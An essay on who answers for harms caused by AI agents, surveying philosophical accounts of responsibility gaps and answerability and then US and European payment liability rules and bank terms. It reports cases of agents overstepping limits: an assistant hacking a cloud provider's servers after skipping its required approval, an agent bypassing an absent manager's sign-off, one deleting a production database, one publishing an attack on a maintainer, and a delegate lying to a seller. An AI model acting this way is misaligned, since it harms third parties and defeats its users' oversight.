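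This means that in some cases nobody will be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept this but deny that it is a responsibility gap, which they define as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that in the supposed examples, either somebody was at fault earlier and can be blamed indirectly, or everyone has a good excuse and what happened was an accident. We do not normally think that blame is missing when something was an accident.

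One of Matthias's own examples supports them. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle across Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, and he does not treat this as a threat to morality. It is then hard to see why the same accident would be a threat if the vehicle were steering itself. The premise that somebody ought to be responsible needs an argument, but Matthias mostly relies on the reader to find it obvious.

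He could reply that such accidents will become much more common as we hand more tasks to machines. That is a good reason to worry, but it is a reason to make the machines safer.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recommend roughly this change of subject, from responsibility gaps to "control gaps". An agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap is a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or at least imitate. Lena's delegate can write to strangers and spend €3,000. If it cannot reliably take into account that a lie would cheat the seller, there is a control gap from the first day, even if it never lies.

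Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that people have a duty to close such gaps, or at least to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They suggest four ways: turning artificial agents into moral agents, keeping them under meaningful human control, safety engineering, and social control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed the idea of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* so that human responsibility would not "evaporate" as machines became more autonomous. As Constantinescu explains it, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and it must be possible to connect what it does with at least one person in the chain of design and use. The second requirement shares the name "tracing" with the method of finding an earlier fault, but it concerns how people set the system up.

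Control gaps seem the better concept for someone deciding whether to release a delegate or how much to let it do. They are less useful to the seller, who has already lost the money and wants to know whom to complain to. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp divides the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", so some questions about responsibility remain.

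### Too many responsible people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the real problem is that too many people are responsible, in the sense of being answerable. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. They need not have been at fault, a controversial claim that needs its own defence.

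In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan owns the car and has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener says that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, and Dan's responsibility does not reduce Carol's. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong their duty to answer is, but not whether they have one.

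The same goes for the testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators, as long as they contributed to the crash and their role obliged them to guard against it. But if Carol had instead designed a faulty backup system that never came into operation, she would not have contributed to the crash and so would not be answerable for it. Even so, many people will often be answerable, and it would be impractical to make all of them answer and unjust to pick out a few. Llorca Albareda similarly argues in *Uncovering the Gap* that the responsibility gap reduces to the older "problem of many hands".

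Kiener's dilemma is less severe for a personal delegate. The seller has a reason to go to Lena first, since she appointed the delegate and it spoke in her name, whereas picking one engineer out of fifty would be arbitrary. But going to Lena first also makes it easier for the company behind the delegate to avoid notice, which is how someone ends up in a moral crumple zone.

Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can object that answerability is not blame, so there may be many people to question but nobody to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where someone needs to be responsible and nobody is. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and we don't call that a gap. He doubts that we would still need blame if the people involved in a harm reliably came forward, explained themselves and showed that they had taken care. If their answers revealed a fault, blame could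 follow. This seems right for real accidents. The seller might still want the money back, but that is a question of liability.

### What the defenders can still say

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They reject both the view that the responsibility gap is a new and intractable problem and the view that it is a false one. Tracing mostly helps with culpability, which is about blame. Moral accountability requires being able to explain to the people affected what happened, and Lena may still be unable to do that. If the seller asks why she said her child was ill, she can explain why she used a delegate, but not why it said that. Kiener would accept a short answer, such as that she took care and it went wrong anyway. The seller may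 reasonably want a fuller explanation, and perhaps nobody can give one.

Defenders can also say that tracing yields too little blame. Suppose Lena was slightly careless with a setting and her delegate ruined someone. We could blame her for the carelessness, but only a little, and the harm would be very large. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge in a footnote that one can define gaps by degree, so that a gap exists when the available blame does not match the severity of what happened. Such a case is harder to dismiss as a mere accident, because somebody did something wrong. But the same mismatch occurs when a driver glances at the radio and kills a cyclist, so it does not show that AI has created a new kind of problem.

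How much this mismatch matters depends on how much blame matters. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the dispute to an old disagreement about the role that "reactive attitudes", such as resentment, should play in a theory of responsibility. A victim with nobody to resent has lost something important if resentment is central to responsibility, but may need only an honest explanation if responsibility is mainly about giving and asking for reasons.

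### The assistant that broke into a server

IMDA's discussion paper works through an invented case that tests most of these ideas. Alice uses a personal assistant made by Company Y, which warns in its terms that the agent may do unexpected things and that users remain responsible for its actions. She gives the assistant access to a document, stored by a cloud provider, Z, that contains her phone number and card details. With each new task, she tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

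One day, Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document and hacks into Z's servers. The hack causes further downtime and accidentally makes other customers' files public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent's written reasoning shows that it judged the hack to be a high-impact action and would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up, so it did not wait.

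The table shows how the conditions for blame apply to each party. It is based on the group's own list of what each party controlled, but the paper gives no verdict on any party.

| Party | Control | Foresight | Possible earlier fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | None during the hack, and the agent ignored her instruction to ask | A wrong booking or an unwanted purchase, but hardly a break-in | Leaving the agent unsupervised overnight, if that is careless |
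| Company Y | Designed the agent, its access limits and its approval steps | Could expect an agent to work around an obstacle | Poor testing, or no approval step that the agent could not skip |
| Model developer | Trained the model and built its safeguards | Could expect the same, though not this particular use | Weak safeguards against illegal acts, or silence about known limits |
| Maker of the browser tool | The tool carried out the agent's clicks correctly | Depends on how the hack worked | Failing to block a site known to be harmful |
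| Z | Its own security, but not the agent | Attacks in general | None, since its security met the industry standard |

Alice fails both conditions, and the hack is difficult to trace to any earlier fault of hers, since she did roughly what a careful person without technical training would do. The group doubted that users should have to watch a general-purpose agent constantly, which would defeat the purpose of having one. She is not responsible on Constantinescu's conditions either, because the veto she had reserved did not work. She did not have control, and Company Y cannot change that by declaring her responsible in its terms of use.

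It is less clear that the companies fail the foresight condition. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column by an executive at Singapore's government technology agency, says that nobody could have predicted the hack, which is true of that particular hack. But a member of IMDA's group described a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval. This is very close to what happened to Alice. The paper also mentions an agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. A company that sells such agents in 2026 can foresee that one might bypass a missing approval, even if it cannot foresee where.

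So whether anyone is to blame depends mainly on what Company Y and the model developer did beforehand. If Company Y relied on the agent to obey a line in a prompt, when it could have built an approval step the agent could not skip, Company Y is to blame because of that decision. If both companies tested the agent thoroughly and built good safeguards, the hack may have been an accident. The group thought this was possible, and left open who should then bear the loss. Kiener would still expect both companies to answer to Z and its customers. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could say there was a control gap well before midnight, because the agent could break into a server and did not respond properly to the reasons against doing so.

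It may also be impossible to find out which of these descriptions is correct. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it would have ignored Alice's instruction however she had worded it, but such reasoning is not always an accurate record of how a model reached its decision. The companies hold the evidence about training and testing. If one of them was careless and nobody can prove it, that company is responsible but escapes blame, which is a serious problem but not a responsibility gap.

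Lena is in a weaker position than Alice, although her delegate did much less damage. A false story is a foreseeable result of sending software to haggle, and Lena, unlike Alice, may never have told her delegate what it must not do.

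## Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose instead that Lena had been careful. She picked a delegate with a good record, told it to be honest, and read through its first few conversations. It invented the sick child anyway, and the seller felt sorry for her and took €300 less for the bike. Lena is not to blame for the lie. But if the seller finds out and writes to her, "it wasn't my fault" would be a poor reply, especially if she still has the bike.

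### Agent-regret

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) adds that the driver is sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child darts out. A passer-by may be horrified that the child is dead, but the driver also regrets that he killed the child. Williams called this feeling agent-regret and wrote that a person can feel it "only towards his past actions" (quoted in *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past*, 2024).

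We have an odd attitude to this feeling. MacKenzie (2017), in *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, discusses Nick, who accidentally breaks some vases in a museum. If Nick feels terrible, we tell him he shouldn't, but if he feels nothing in particular, we think less of him. Perhaps we are rightly telling Nick that he is not to blame, while still expecting him to care that he was the one who broke the vases, which he can do without blaming himself.

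Lena may not be able to feel agent-regret about the lie, because she only sent the delegate that told it. The child would also be alive if the manager hadn't sent the lorry driver out that morning, but we would not expect the manager to feel like someone who had killed a child. Although Lena sent an AI rather than another person, this doesn't put her in the driver's position, because she still didn't tell the lie herself.

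It makes more sense for Lena to regret the purchase. She had authorized it, so on Hobbes's account it is her own act, and the seller agreed to the price only because of a lie. She can regret having bought the bike that way, much as someone might regret having bought a watch that turns out to be stolen. Alice, whose assistant hacked into a server while she slept, made no such purchase, so she can regret only that she left the assistant running.

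### A duty to take responsibility

Lena cannot work out from her regret what to do for the seller. Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate, but explains it by a duty to take responsibility. In Enoch's view, the lorry driver is not responsible for the child's death, but he can make himself responsible, and morality may require him to.

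Enoch thinks people can take responsibility only for some events. They are already responsible for their own actions, whether or not they acknowledge it, and nobody alive today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, whatever they say. The events in between, which Enoch calls the penumbra of a person's agency, include the actions of their country, the actions of their young children, and the uncontrolled consequences of what they do themselves. Bad luck can give one driver a duty that an equally careful driver doesn't have, but Enoch sees no paradox in that, because nearly all our duties depend on circumstances.

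This view extends to delegates fairly easily. Two of the three examples concern what other people do, so it cannot matter that Lena did not type the message herself. She is also much closer to her delegate than most citizens are to their government, since she picked it, gave it its task and can get rid of it.

But the view is awkward for the seller, because Lena does not owe them an apology until she takes responsibility. Until then, she only has a duty to take on the duty to apologise.

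### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, argues that this extra step is often unnecessary. In one example, Alex's teenage daughter, Betty, commits an armed robbery. Alex did not encourage her or bring her up badly. Still, something seems wrong if he reacts just as a decent stranger would and does nothing for the victims. Enoch would say that Alex has failed to take on certain duties, but Goetze says that he has simply failed to apologise and help, so he must have had those duties already.

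Enoch replies with a version of the lorry case in which the child survives. One driver never visits the hospital, while another visits once and never comes back. Enoch says that the first has not taken responsibility, while the second has taken it but not lived up to it. He says this difference disappears if both had the same duties all along. Goetze answers that the second driver did part of what he owed and the first did none of it, which seems to preserve all that matters in the distinction.

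Goetze traces these duties to moral entanglement, the ways a person's identity and agency are bound up with what someone or something else does. Entanglement comes in degrees. An expatriate with few remaining ties to her country may have no duties arising from its war crimes, while a citizen who merely ignores politics may have to take on some new duties. Alex has duties from the start. If he had told Betty to commit the robbery, he would also share the fault.

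*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) applies this to autonomous systems. It is mainly about the professionals who build them, but it includes people who use them, because their choices also affect how a system behaves. It compares them to parents whose child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents apologise and help clean up, although neither of them poured it. They can also take some credit when things go well, as a dog's owner can if the dog rescues a stranger.

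The part of this account about agency fits Lena, who wrote the mandate and sent the delegate to this seller, but the part about identity fits her badly. Being a parent is central to most parents' lives, but having a shopping agent is not, so Lena would owe the seller rather little, and perhaps less if she hardly thought about her delegate. That can't be right, because a man who is indifferent to his dog owes no less to the postman it bites. Basing duties on identity would also mean that Lena owed more if her delegate were a digital twin, although the seller would have lost the same €300.

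Goetze adds that entanglement arises because it is unclear where one's own agency ends, but with a delegate the boundary may be clear. A log could show that Lena told the software to be honest and that it made up the story anyway. The log would be good evidence that she is not to blame, but she would still owe the seller an answer.

### Taking responsibility at will

Kiener once asked whether, if AI does create responsibility gaps, somebody could close one just by volunteering to take responsibility, as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it.

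Two other philosophers, Champagne and Tonkens, had proposed something like this for autonomous weapons. A senior commander would accept in advance the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did. Kiener objects that blame requires a fault. If the commander was at fault, we can blame her whether or not she accepted blame in advance. If she wasn't, her acceptance does not make blame appropriate, just as calling yourself hateful does not make it appropriate for others to hate you.

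Kiener thinks people can take on answerability, which here often includes a duty to apologise, check on the victim and take precautions. The argument relies on a comparison with promises. A promise gives the other person some control over what the promiser has to do, since they can insist on it or let the promiser off. Victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, rather than just happening to get one. Only people who had a part in making or using the system can meet this interest. Lena is closer to the harm than any engineer, though an engineer could probably explain more of it.

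On Kiener's account, Lena takes on an obligation to the seller when she writes "I take full responsibility." If she then ignores the seller's questions, she wrongs the seller again, much as if she had broken a promise. One objection is that this kind of responsibility means little, because the declaration takes five seconds to write and public figures make it all the time without consequences. That objection succeeds only if nobody can hold Lena to what she wrote.

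Something close to that has already happened. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece by the physician Adam Schiavi, describes what an AI agent did after Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, rejected its code. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post attacking him as prejudiced. Its owner later got in touch anonymously to explain that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. Shambaugh got part of an explanation, but he could hardly hold an anonymous owner to anything further. The owner may also have been at fault, since the lack of oversight was presumably the owner's doing.

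The other objection is that voluntary responsibility is arbitrary. Two sellers might lose the same amount to the same lie, but only the one who dealt with a generous user would have someone take responsibility for the loss. Kiener admits that volunteers cannot be relied on to close every responsibility gap, but argues that taking responsibility is sometimes a duty, at least when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do it. Society could also make accepting answerability a condition of certain roles.

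Requiring Lena to take responsibility helps, but it makes her volunteering less important. If she has to take responsibility, then arguably, as Goetze holds, she already owed the seller an explanation. On Kiener's later view, that AI leaves too many people answerable, she may have been answerable from the start. Volunteering would still be useful, because it gives the seller one person to deal with and can turn a vague duty into a definite commitment the seller can hold her to, such as sending €300 by Friday.

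### Vicarious responsibility

The philosophers Daniela Glavaničová and Matteo Pascucci start with relationships that people choose to enter. They separate the party that contributed to a harm from the party that has to bear the consequences. If a small child breaks an expensive vase in a hotel, the child contributed to the damage, but somebody else has to make up for it. In their account, one party is vicariously responsible for an outcome when four conditions hold:

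- the outcome is of a kind that law or morality prohibits
- another party, which need not be human, helped to cause it
- the first party voluntarily entered a relationship with the second
- outcomes of that kind fall within the scope of the relationship

For example, if Andrew's cat bites the neighbour, Andrew has to answer for it. A university has to answer for a researcher who carelessly leaks students' data, but not for one who smashes a pub window on a free evening. A car's owner may have to answer for a driver who borrowed the car, but not for one who took it without asking.

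Andrew may have to answer for the bite even if he was not careless, and answering for it does not make it his own act. Glavaničová and Pascucci follow the philosopher Thomas Scanlon in distinguishing what people owe others because of their choices from whether they can be criticised for an act as their own. Of these accounts, this one applies most naturally to a delegate, since it never depended on anyone's bodily movements. Lena meets all four conditions, because deceiving a seller is a recognisable way for haggling to go wrong. Alice's case is harder, because breaking into a server seems to be outside the scope of booking a class, yet courts have sometimes held employers liable even for their employees' deliberate crimes.

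Glavaničová and Pascucci argue that it is fair to make someone answer for harm that wasn't her fault because she entered the relationship voluntarily. They mention that such relationships usually bring benefits, but only to explain why anyone would accept the risk. This argument seems too quick, since people often enter relationships on terms they had no power to change. For AI, *Vicarious liability* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2022) proposes holding manufacturers liable and finds more problems with holding owners or users liable. The same paper points out that the prevailing justification for an employer's liability is that an enterprise both creates a risk and brings benefits.

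### Crumple zones and scapegoats

All these views ask people to answer for harm that was not their fault, and others may benefit from that. This risks creating what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

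Sweeney warns that companies could set up avatars of their employees to deliberately make them answer for harm that isn't their fault. When an AI system does harm, people often blame the leaders of the organisation that used it. A leader who wants to avoid this has a motive to put an employee's name and face on the system.

Suppose that Maya, the design lead whose twin commits her to deadlines, cannot switch the twin off, and that her employer built it from her emails. The twin promises a client a redesign by Friday. Nobody can finish it in time, and the client loses money. The promise is arguably in the penumbra of Maya's agency. The twin has her voice and habits, so she is closely entangled with it, and she voluntarily took a job that includes scheduling. If Maya is conscientious, she will apologise, and her employer may be happy to do nothing more.

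*Responsibility beyond Control* raises the possibility that people can take on too much responsibility for things they do not control, as Maya seems to be doing. Goetze also recognises that demands to take responsibility can go too far, as when people expected all Muslims to answer for the attacks of 11 September 2001, but leaves the ethics of such demands for later work.

Comparing Maya with Lena suggests where to draw the line. Lena still has the €300, whereas any benefit from the twin's promise went to Maya's employer. Lena could have done the haggling herself, or told the delegate to check with her first. Maya had no such choice, and clicking "accept" on a company's terms of use would not have given her one. Lena can also return the money, correct the story and stop the delegate from haggling again, while Maya can do little except apologise.

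Benefit, choice, or the ability to stop or repair the harm is not enough on its own to make someone answerable for it. Lena's flatmate may enjoy the bike as much as she does but does not have to explain the lie, and a rich stranger could easily refund the seller but has no duty to. The three also support different duties. Because Lena gained from the lie, she should give back what she gained. Because she chose to delegate, she should explain that choice. Because she can change or switch off the delegate, she should make sure it does not do the same to the next seller.

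Undark's proposal for agents that act in public combines two of these. Every agent would have a publicly named owner who authorised its scope and stays answerable for it, and that owner would have an absolute right to pause or disable it. This right makes it fair to hold the owner answerable. Maya would be a scapegoat if her employer put her name on the twin but kept the power to turn it off.

Treating the duties separately also helps in Alice's case. She can tell the cloud provider what her assistant did, cut off the assistant's access, and explain why she left it running overnight. But she did not profit from the stolen identities and has no way to restore them, so it would be unfair to make her answer for that part of the harm as if she were the company that built the assistant.

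People who are harmed also have to decide how to treat someone who is not at fault. Wojtowicz, in *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, argues that we should learn to respond to those who are not at fault without blaming them, and draws ideas from tort law and restorative justice. The seller could ask Lena for the €300 and an explanation without calling her a liar.

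## Who pays when a delegate buys the wrong thing

The lie about the sick child cost the seller money, but a delegate can also lose its own user's money. Suppose Lena wants the cargo bike to take her two small children to nursery, and the delegate buys one she can't use. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that software cannot own property under US law, so somebody other than the delegate has to bear the loss.

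The delegate might have gone wrong in any of these ways:

- It misread her request. She asked for a cargo bike, and it paid €2,400 for a flat-bed model made for carrying crates.
- It exceeded the mandate. It found a bike with two child seats but paid €3,400, when her limit was €3,000.
- The seller deceived it. The advertisement described the frame as sound, and the frame is cracked.

In the case of the flat-bed bike, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The seller described it accurately and knew nothing about the children, so there is no good reason to make the seller take it back. That leaves Lena and the company that makes the delegate to bear the loss. If she mentioned child seats and the delegate ignored her, the company sold her a product that doesn't work properly, and it should pay. If she only wrote "cargo bike", the loss is more naturally hers, because she could have prevented it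 by adding "with child seats", even though she wronged no one by leaving those words out.

When the delegate overspends, Lena has a much better claim against the company, because she set a clear limit. Her loss is harder to measure. If the bike is worth €3,400, she got her money's worth, but that doesn't help much if she needed the extra €400 for rent.

Blame for the cracked frame is easy to assign, because the seller lied and owes Lena a refund. But if the seller has disappeared, someone who did not lie must bear the loss. The company could spread it over all its customers and make the delegate ask for photographs of the frame in future, while Lena can do neither. Those are good reasons for the company to pay, even if it took every reasonable care.

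### Debit cards and credit cards in the United States

If Lena lived in the United States, the purchase would probably be valid. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form binding contracts that no human has reviewed. She would still want to know whether her bank had to refund her.

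For debit cards and bank transfers, who pays depends on Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the card or login, so it may not cover a delegate that pays €3,400 on a €3,000 limit, even though that looks like acting without authority. According to the official commentary, if a family member or co-worker with the card or login goes beyond what the customer allowed, the customer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

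The rule applies to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, and a delegate is neither. That probably doesn't help Lena. Arguably, she gave her login to the company behind the delegate, which is an organisation. Alternatively, according to Dickinson Wright, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In that case, Lena made the payment herself. She bears the loss either way, and since she has the bike, she would struggle to show that she got no benefit. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* treats the legal position between user and bank as largely settled and locates the real risk in disputes between users and the companies that provide the agents.

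Lena pays the full price of the bike even though she was careful. By contrast, if a man writes his PIN on his debit card and then loses the card, his carelessness does not increase what he owes under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*. He pays at most $50 if he reports the loss within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 if he reports it later, although he can lose more if thefts appear on his statement and he doesn't report them for over 60 days. The difference makes sense if the rule is based on information rather than fault. Lena's bank can check the login but can't see what she told her delegate, whereas she can withdraw the delegate's permission whenever she likes.

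The rule gives odder results when there is a swindler. Suppose a fake seller hacks into the delegate company's computers, copies Lena's card details and spends her money. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) treat such payments as unauthorised, even if the customer willingly shared her details with the company. Now suppose the fake seller tricks the delegate into sending the money. Lena had given the delegate access to her account, so the exclusion seems to apply. She might lose $50 in the first case and the full amount in the second, even though the swindler is just as guilty in both.

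She is better protected if she pays by credit card. According to Mondaq, a credit-card payment counts as authorised even if the authority was only implied or apparent, but the cardholder can dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant then bears the loss. If a customer denies authorising a payment at all, the card issuer can pass the cost of the refund to the merchant unless the merchant has good evidence of authorisation, according to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. So a shop that described the flat-bed bike honestly could end up paying for a misreading it did not cause.

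### The terms that Target and the banks have written

The retailer Target added a section on AI agents to its terms in March 2026, shortly before Google launched a feature that buys things for people. The section in Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) covers only agents that both the customer and Target have approved. Target does not promise that such an agent will do exactly what the customer intends, so the customer pays if the agent misunderstands them.

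Target's terms are less clear about what happens when the agent exceeds its mandate. One paragraph treats an agent's actions as the customer's if they fall "within the scope of your approved permissions". Another treats purchases by an authorised agent as authorised and doesn't mention scope. The narrower reading is probably right, because Target also undertakes to judge disputes by the permissions in force at the time. Customers must review what the agent does and promptly report anything outside those permissions. According to ConductAtlas' *User Must Monitor Agent Activity* (2026), the August 2026 version of the terms still included this duty.

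Press reports were broadly right that these terms make customers pay for the software's mistakes. But Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that a Target spokesperson also said customers can return what the agent buys under the usual policy. Someone who receives the wrong pram may lose only the time it takes to send it back.

In November 2026, the bank Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that warns customers not to let third-party AI agents into their accounts. If a customer does so anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, and accepts no duty to investigate even if the agent acted against its instructions. The customer is responsible for misread instructions, unintended actions and actions beyond the agent's authority. If the customer's login leaks from the agent to other people, Citi treats what they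 do as authorised too. The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) allows outside agents but lets the bank treat their requests as coming directly from the customer. The May version of the bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for a human delegate's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend". JPMorgan Chase will have a similar term for AI agents from January 2027, although it does not let them log in with customers' passwords, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. A delegate could then recommend a payment but not make it without approval.

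Customers cannot sign away their rights under the law behind Regulation E, and no agreement can make them pay more for an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. Citi acknowledges this by adding "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law" to its list of what customers are responsible for. Its term about overspending roughly matches the existing rule for family members and co-workers. Its term about leaked logins is more doubtful, because it seems to conflict with how the CFPB treats hacked payments.

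There is no agreed answer yet on who pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. American Express has a scheme that extends its purchase protections to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that in September 2026, six banks including NatWest and ING called the current allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient". Two months later, a US senator asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should be responsible if a rogue agent moved a customer's money. Jurata declined to take a position, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

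### European rules

Lena pays in euros, so European law matters more to her. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that under most European civil law, an agent's purchase binds the user only if it is within the agent's mandate. If the delegate exceeds its mandate, the seller generally cannot enforce the purchase against Lena unless she made it look as if the delegate had permission. She can then make a claim against the company that supplied the delegate, under their contract or, if there is damage, under product liability law.

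This is compatible with the American rule on overspending, although the two seem opposed. Rida is discussing whether the seller can hold Lena to the purchase, while Regulation E covers whether her bank must refund the payment. A person could win against the seller and still have no claim on the bank.

In Europe, a buyer can undo a purchase because of the seller's fraud, and because of some mistakes. Cancelling is a simpler remedy for a misreading. In both the EU and the UK, a consumer who buys online from a business can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, so nobody has to establish whose mistake it was. This right does not help Lena, whose second-hand bike came from a private seller.

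### Whether accepting the terms makes it her choice

A bank could defend its terms by pointing out that customers agreed to them. Lena chose to connect a delegate to her account. If she saw the warning and went ahead for the convenience, perhaps she should also bear the losses.

The strength of this argument depends on how she agreed. Target's customers must expressly enable an agent and can limit what it may do. Wells Fargo's customers accept the new terms just by continuing to use online banking after 24 November. That is much weaker consent, and it is close to accepting generic terms, which Mateescu does not count as authorising anything.

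Even the best consent of this kind would only make Lena responsible for the cost of the flat-bed bike, without making the choice hers. Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorised by the customer, and also holds her responsible for actions that "exceed the authority granted by you". An action cannot both exceed the authority she gave and be authorised by her, unless "authorised" just means that Citi will charge her for it. If a stranger uses the leaked login to empty her account, she hasn't chosen the transfer, even if Citi considers it authorised. Citibank is more candid in a card agreement, which requires cardholders to pay for purchases by people they let use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible" for them.

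Lena chose to send a delegate, but she didn't choose to buy a flat-bed bike. One might reply that she took a gamble, and that people own the results of their gambles. If she bets on a horse and it loses, the loss is certainly hers, but she chose only to bet, and it would be silly to infer that she wanted the horse to lose.

The case for holding the user responsible is stronger when she deliberately leaves the choice open. If she tells the delegate to surprise her with any novel under €20, she can hardly disown the purchase just because the novel is dull, even though the delegate picked it.

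### Spending limits and signed mandates

The best reason for making Lena pay when her delegate overspends was that nobody else could see the limit. That reason no longer applies if the merchant can see it too. Rida describes how a European digital identity wallet could carry an official statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for a particular user, and how a merchant could check that statement before the sale. A merchant who can see a €3,000 limit and still accepts €3,400 has been careless, so it seems fair for the merchant to bear the loss.

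Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed mandates for a similar purpose. A digital signature shows who approved a document and whether anybody has changed it since. Under the protocol as Google announced it in 2025, a user who is present signs for the actual basket, with its items and prices. A user who will be away signs a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as a maximum price, and the agent buys something that meets them.

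A user who signs for a basket has seen the bike and decided to buy it, much as in any online shop, while one who signs in advance has only decided what the delegate may do. An advance signature can prove that a purchase was within the mandate, but it can't show that the user would have picked that bike.

Signed mandates therefore help Lena most when the delegate overspends, and could make her position worse when it misreads her request. Suppose she types "cargo bike for the nursery run", the delegate turns this into a mandate for "one cargo bike, up to €3,000", and she signs without noticing that it leaves out the seats. The flat-bed bike fits the mandate, and the merchant has strong evidence that she authorised it. If the seller lied about the frame, the mandate helps her only if it covers the bike's condition. A signed requirement for an "undamaged frame" would show that she never authorised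 buying a cracked one.

Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that many disputes will depend on who can prove what the agent had permission to do. It reports that Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. Lena should have a copy of those records too, or she may have to rely on the company she is complaining about.

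Proof of what Lena allowed does not determine who pays when a purchase fits the mandate but is still wrong. In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar agrees with a critic who finds AP2 and similar protocols strong on technology but short on commercial terms. Target filled that gap with its own terms. Until someone fills it more evenly, a low spending limit is Lena's most dependable protection. With a limit of €50 per purchase, a misreading costs her at most €50 each time, provided the payment system enforces the limit rather than the delegate.

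## Whether a delegate's promise binds its user

A delegate can commit its user's time as well as her money. Suppose the seller of the cargo bike mentions moving house on Sunday, and Lena's delegate replies, "I'll collect it by Saturday, I promise." The seller turns away another buyer. Lena had never thought about when she would collect the bike. She reads the message on Friday evening, when she already has plans for the weekend.

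It would be decent of her to go anyway. It is harder to say whether she owes it to the seller. If she does, the seller could accuse her of breaking a promise if she stayed at home.

In *On Promises*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on the law of war and peace, the Dutch jurist Grotius distinguishes three ways of speaking about the future. A person can sincerely state what she now intends, and may later change her mind without blame. She can show that she is resolved to do something, which gives her a duty but gives nobody a right to insist on it. Or she can show that she means to give the other person that right, and only this is a full promise. The delegate's message reads like a full promise, but Lena had no intention of any kind about Saturday.

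### An act of will

On one family of theories, promising is a normative power, meaning an ability to change what people owe each other by an act intended to change it. Joseph Raz thinks we have this power because it is valuable to us, since people who can commit themselves to others can cooperate more easily and have more control over their own lives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Promises*, 2008). David Owens thinks that people often want the authority to decide what somebody else must do, and that promises give it to them. If I promise to drive you home, you can decide whether I have to, whereas if I just say that I will, I have only given you information. Seana Shiffrin describes a promise as transferring one's right to act otherwise to the other person.

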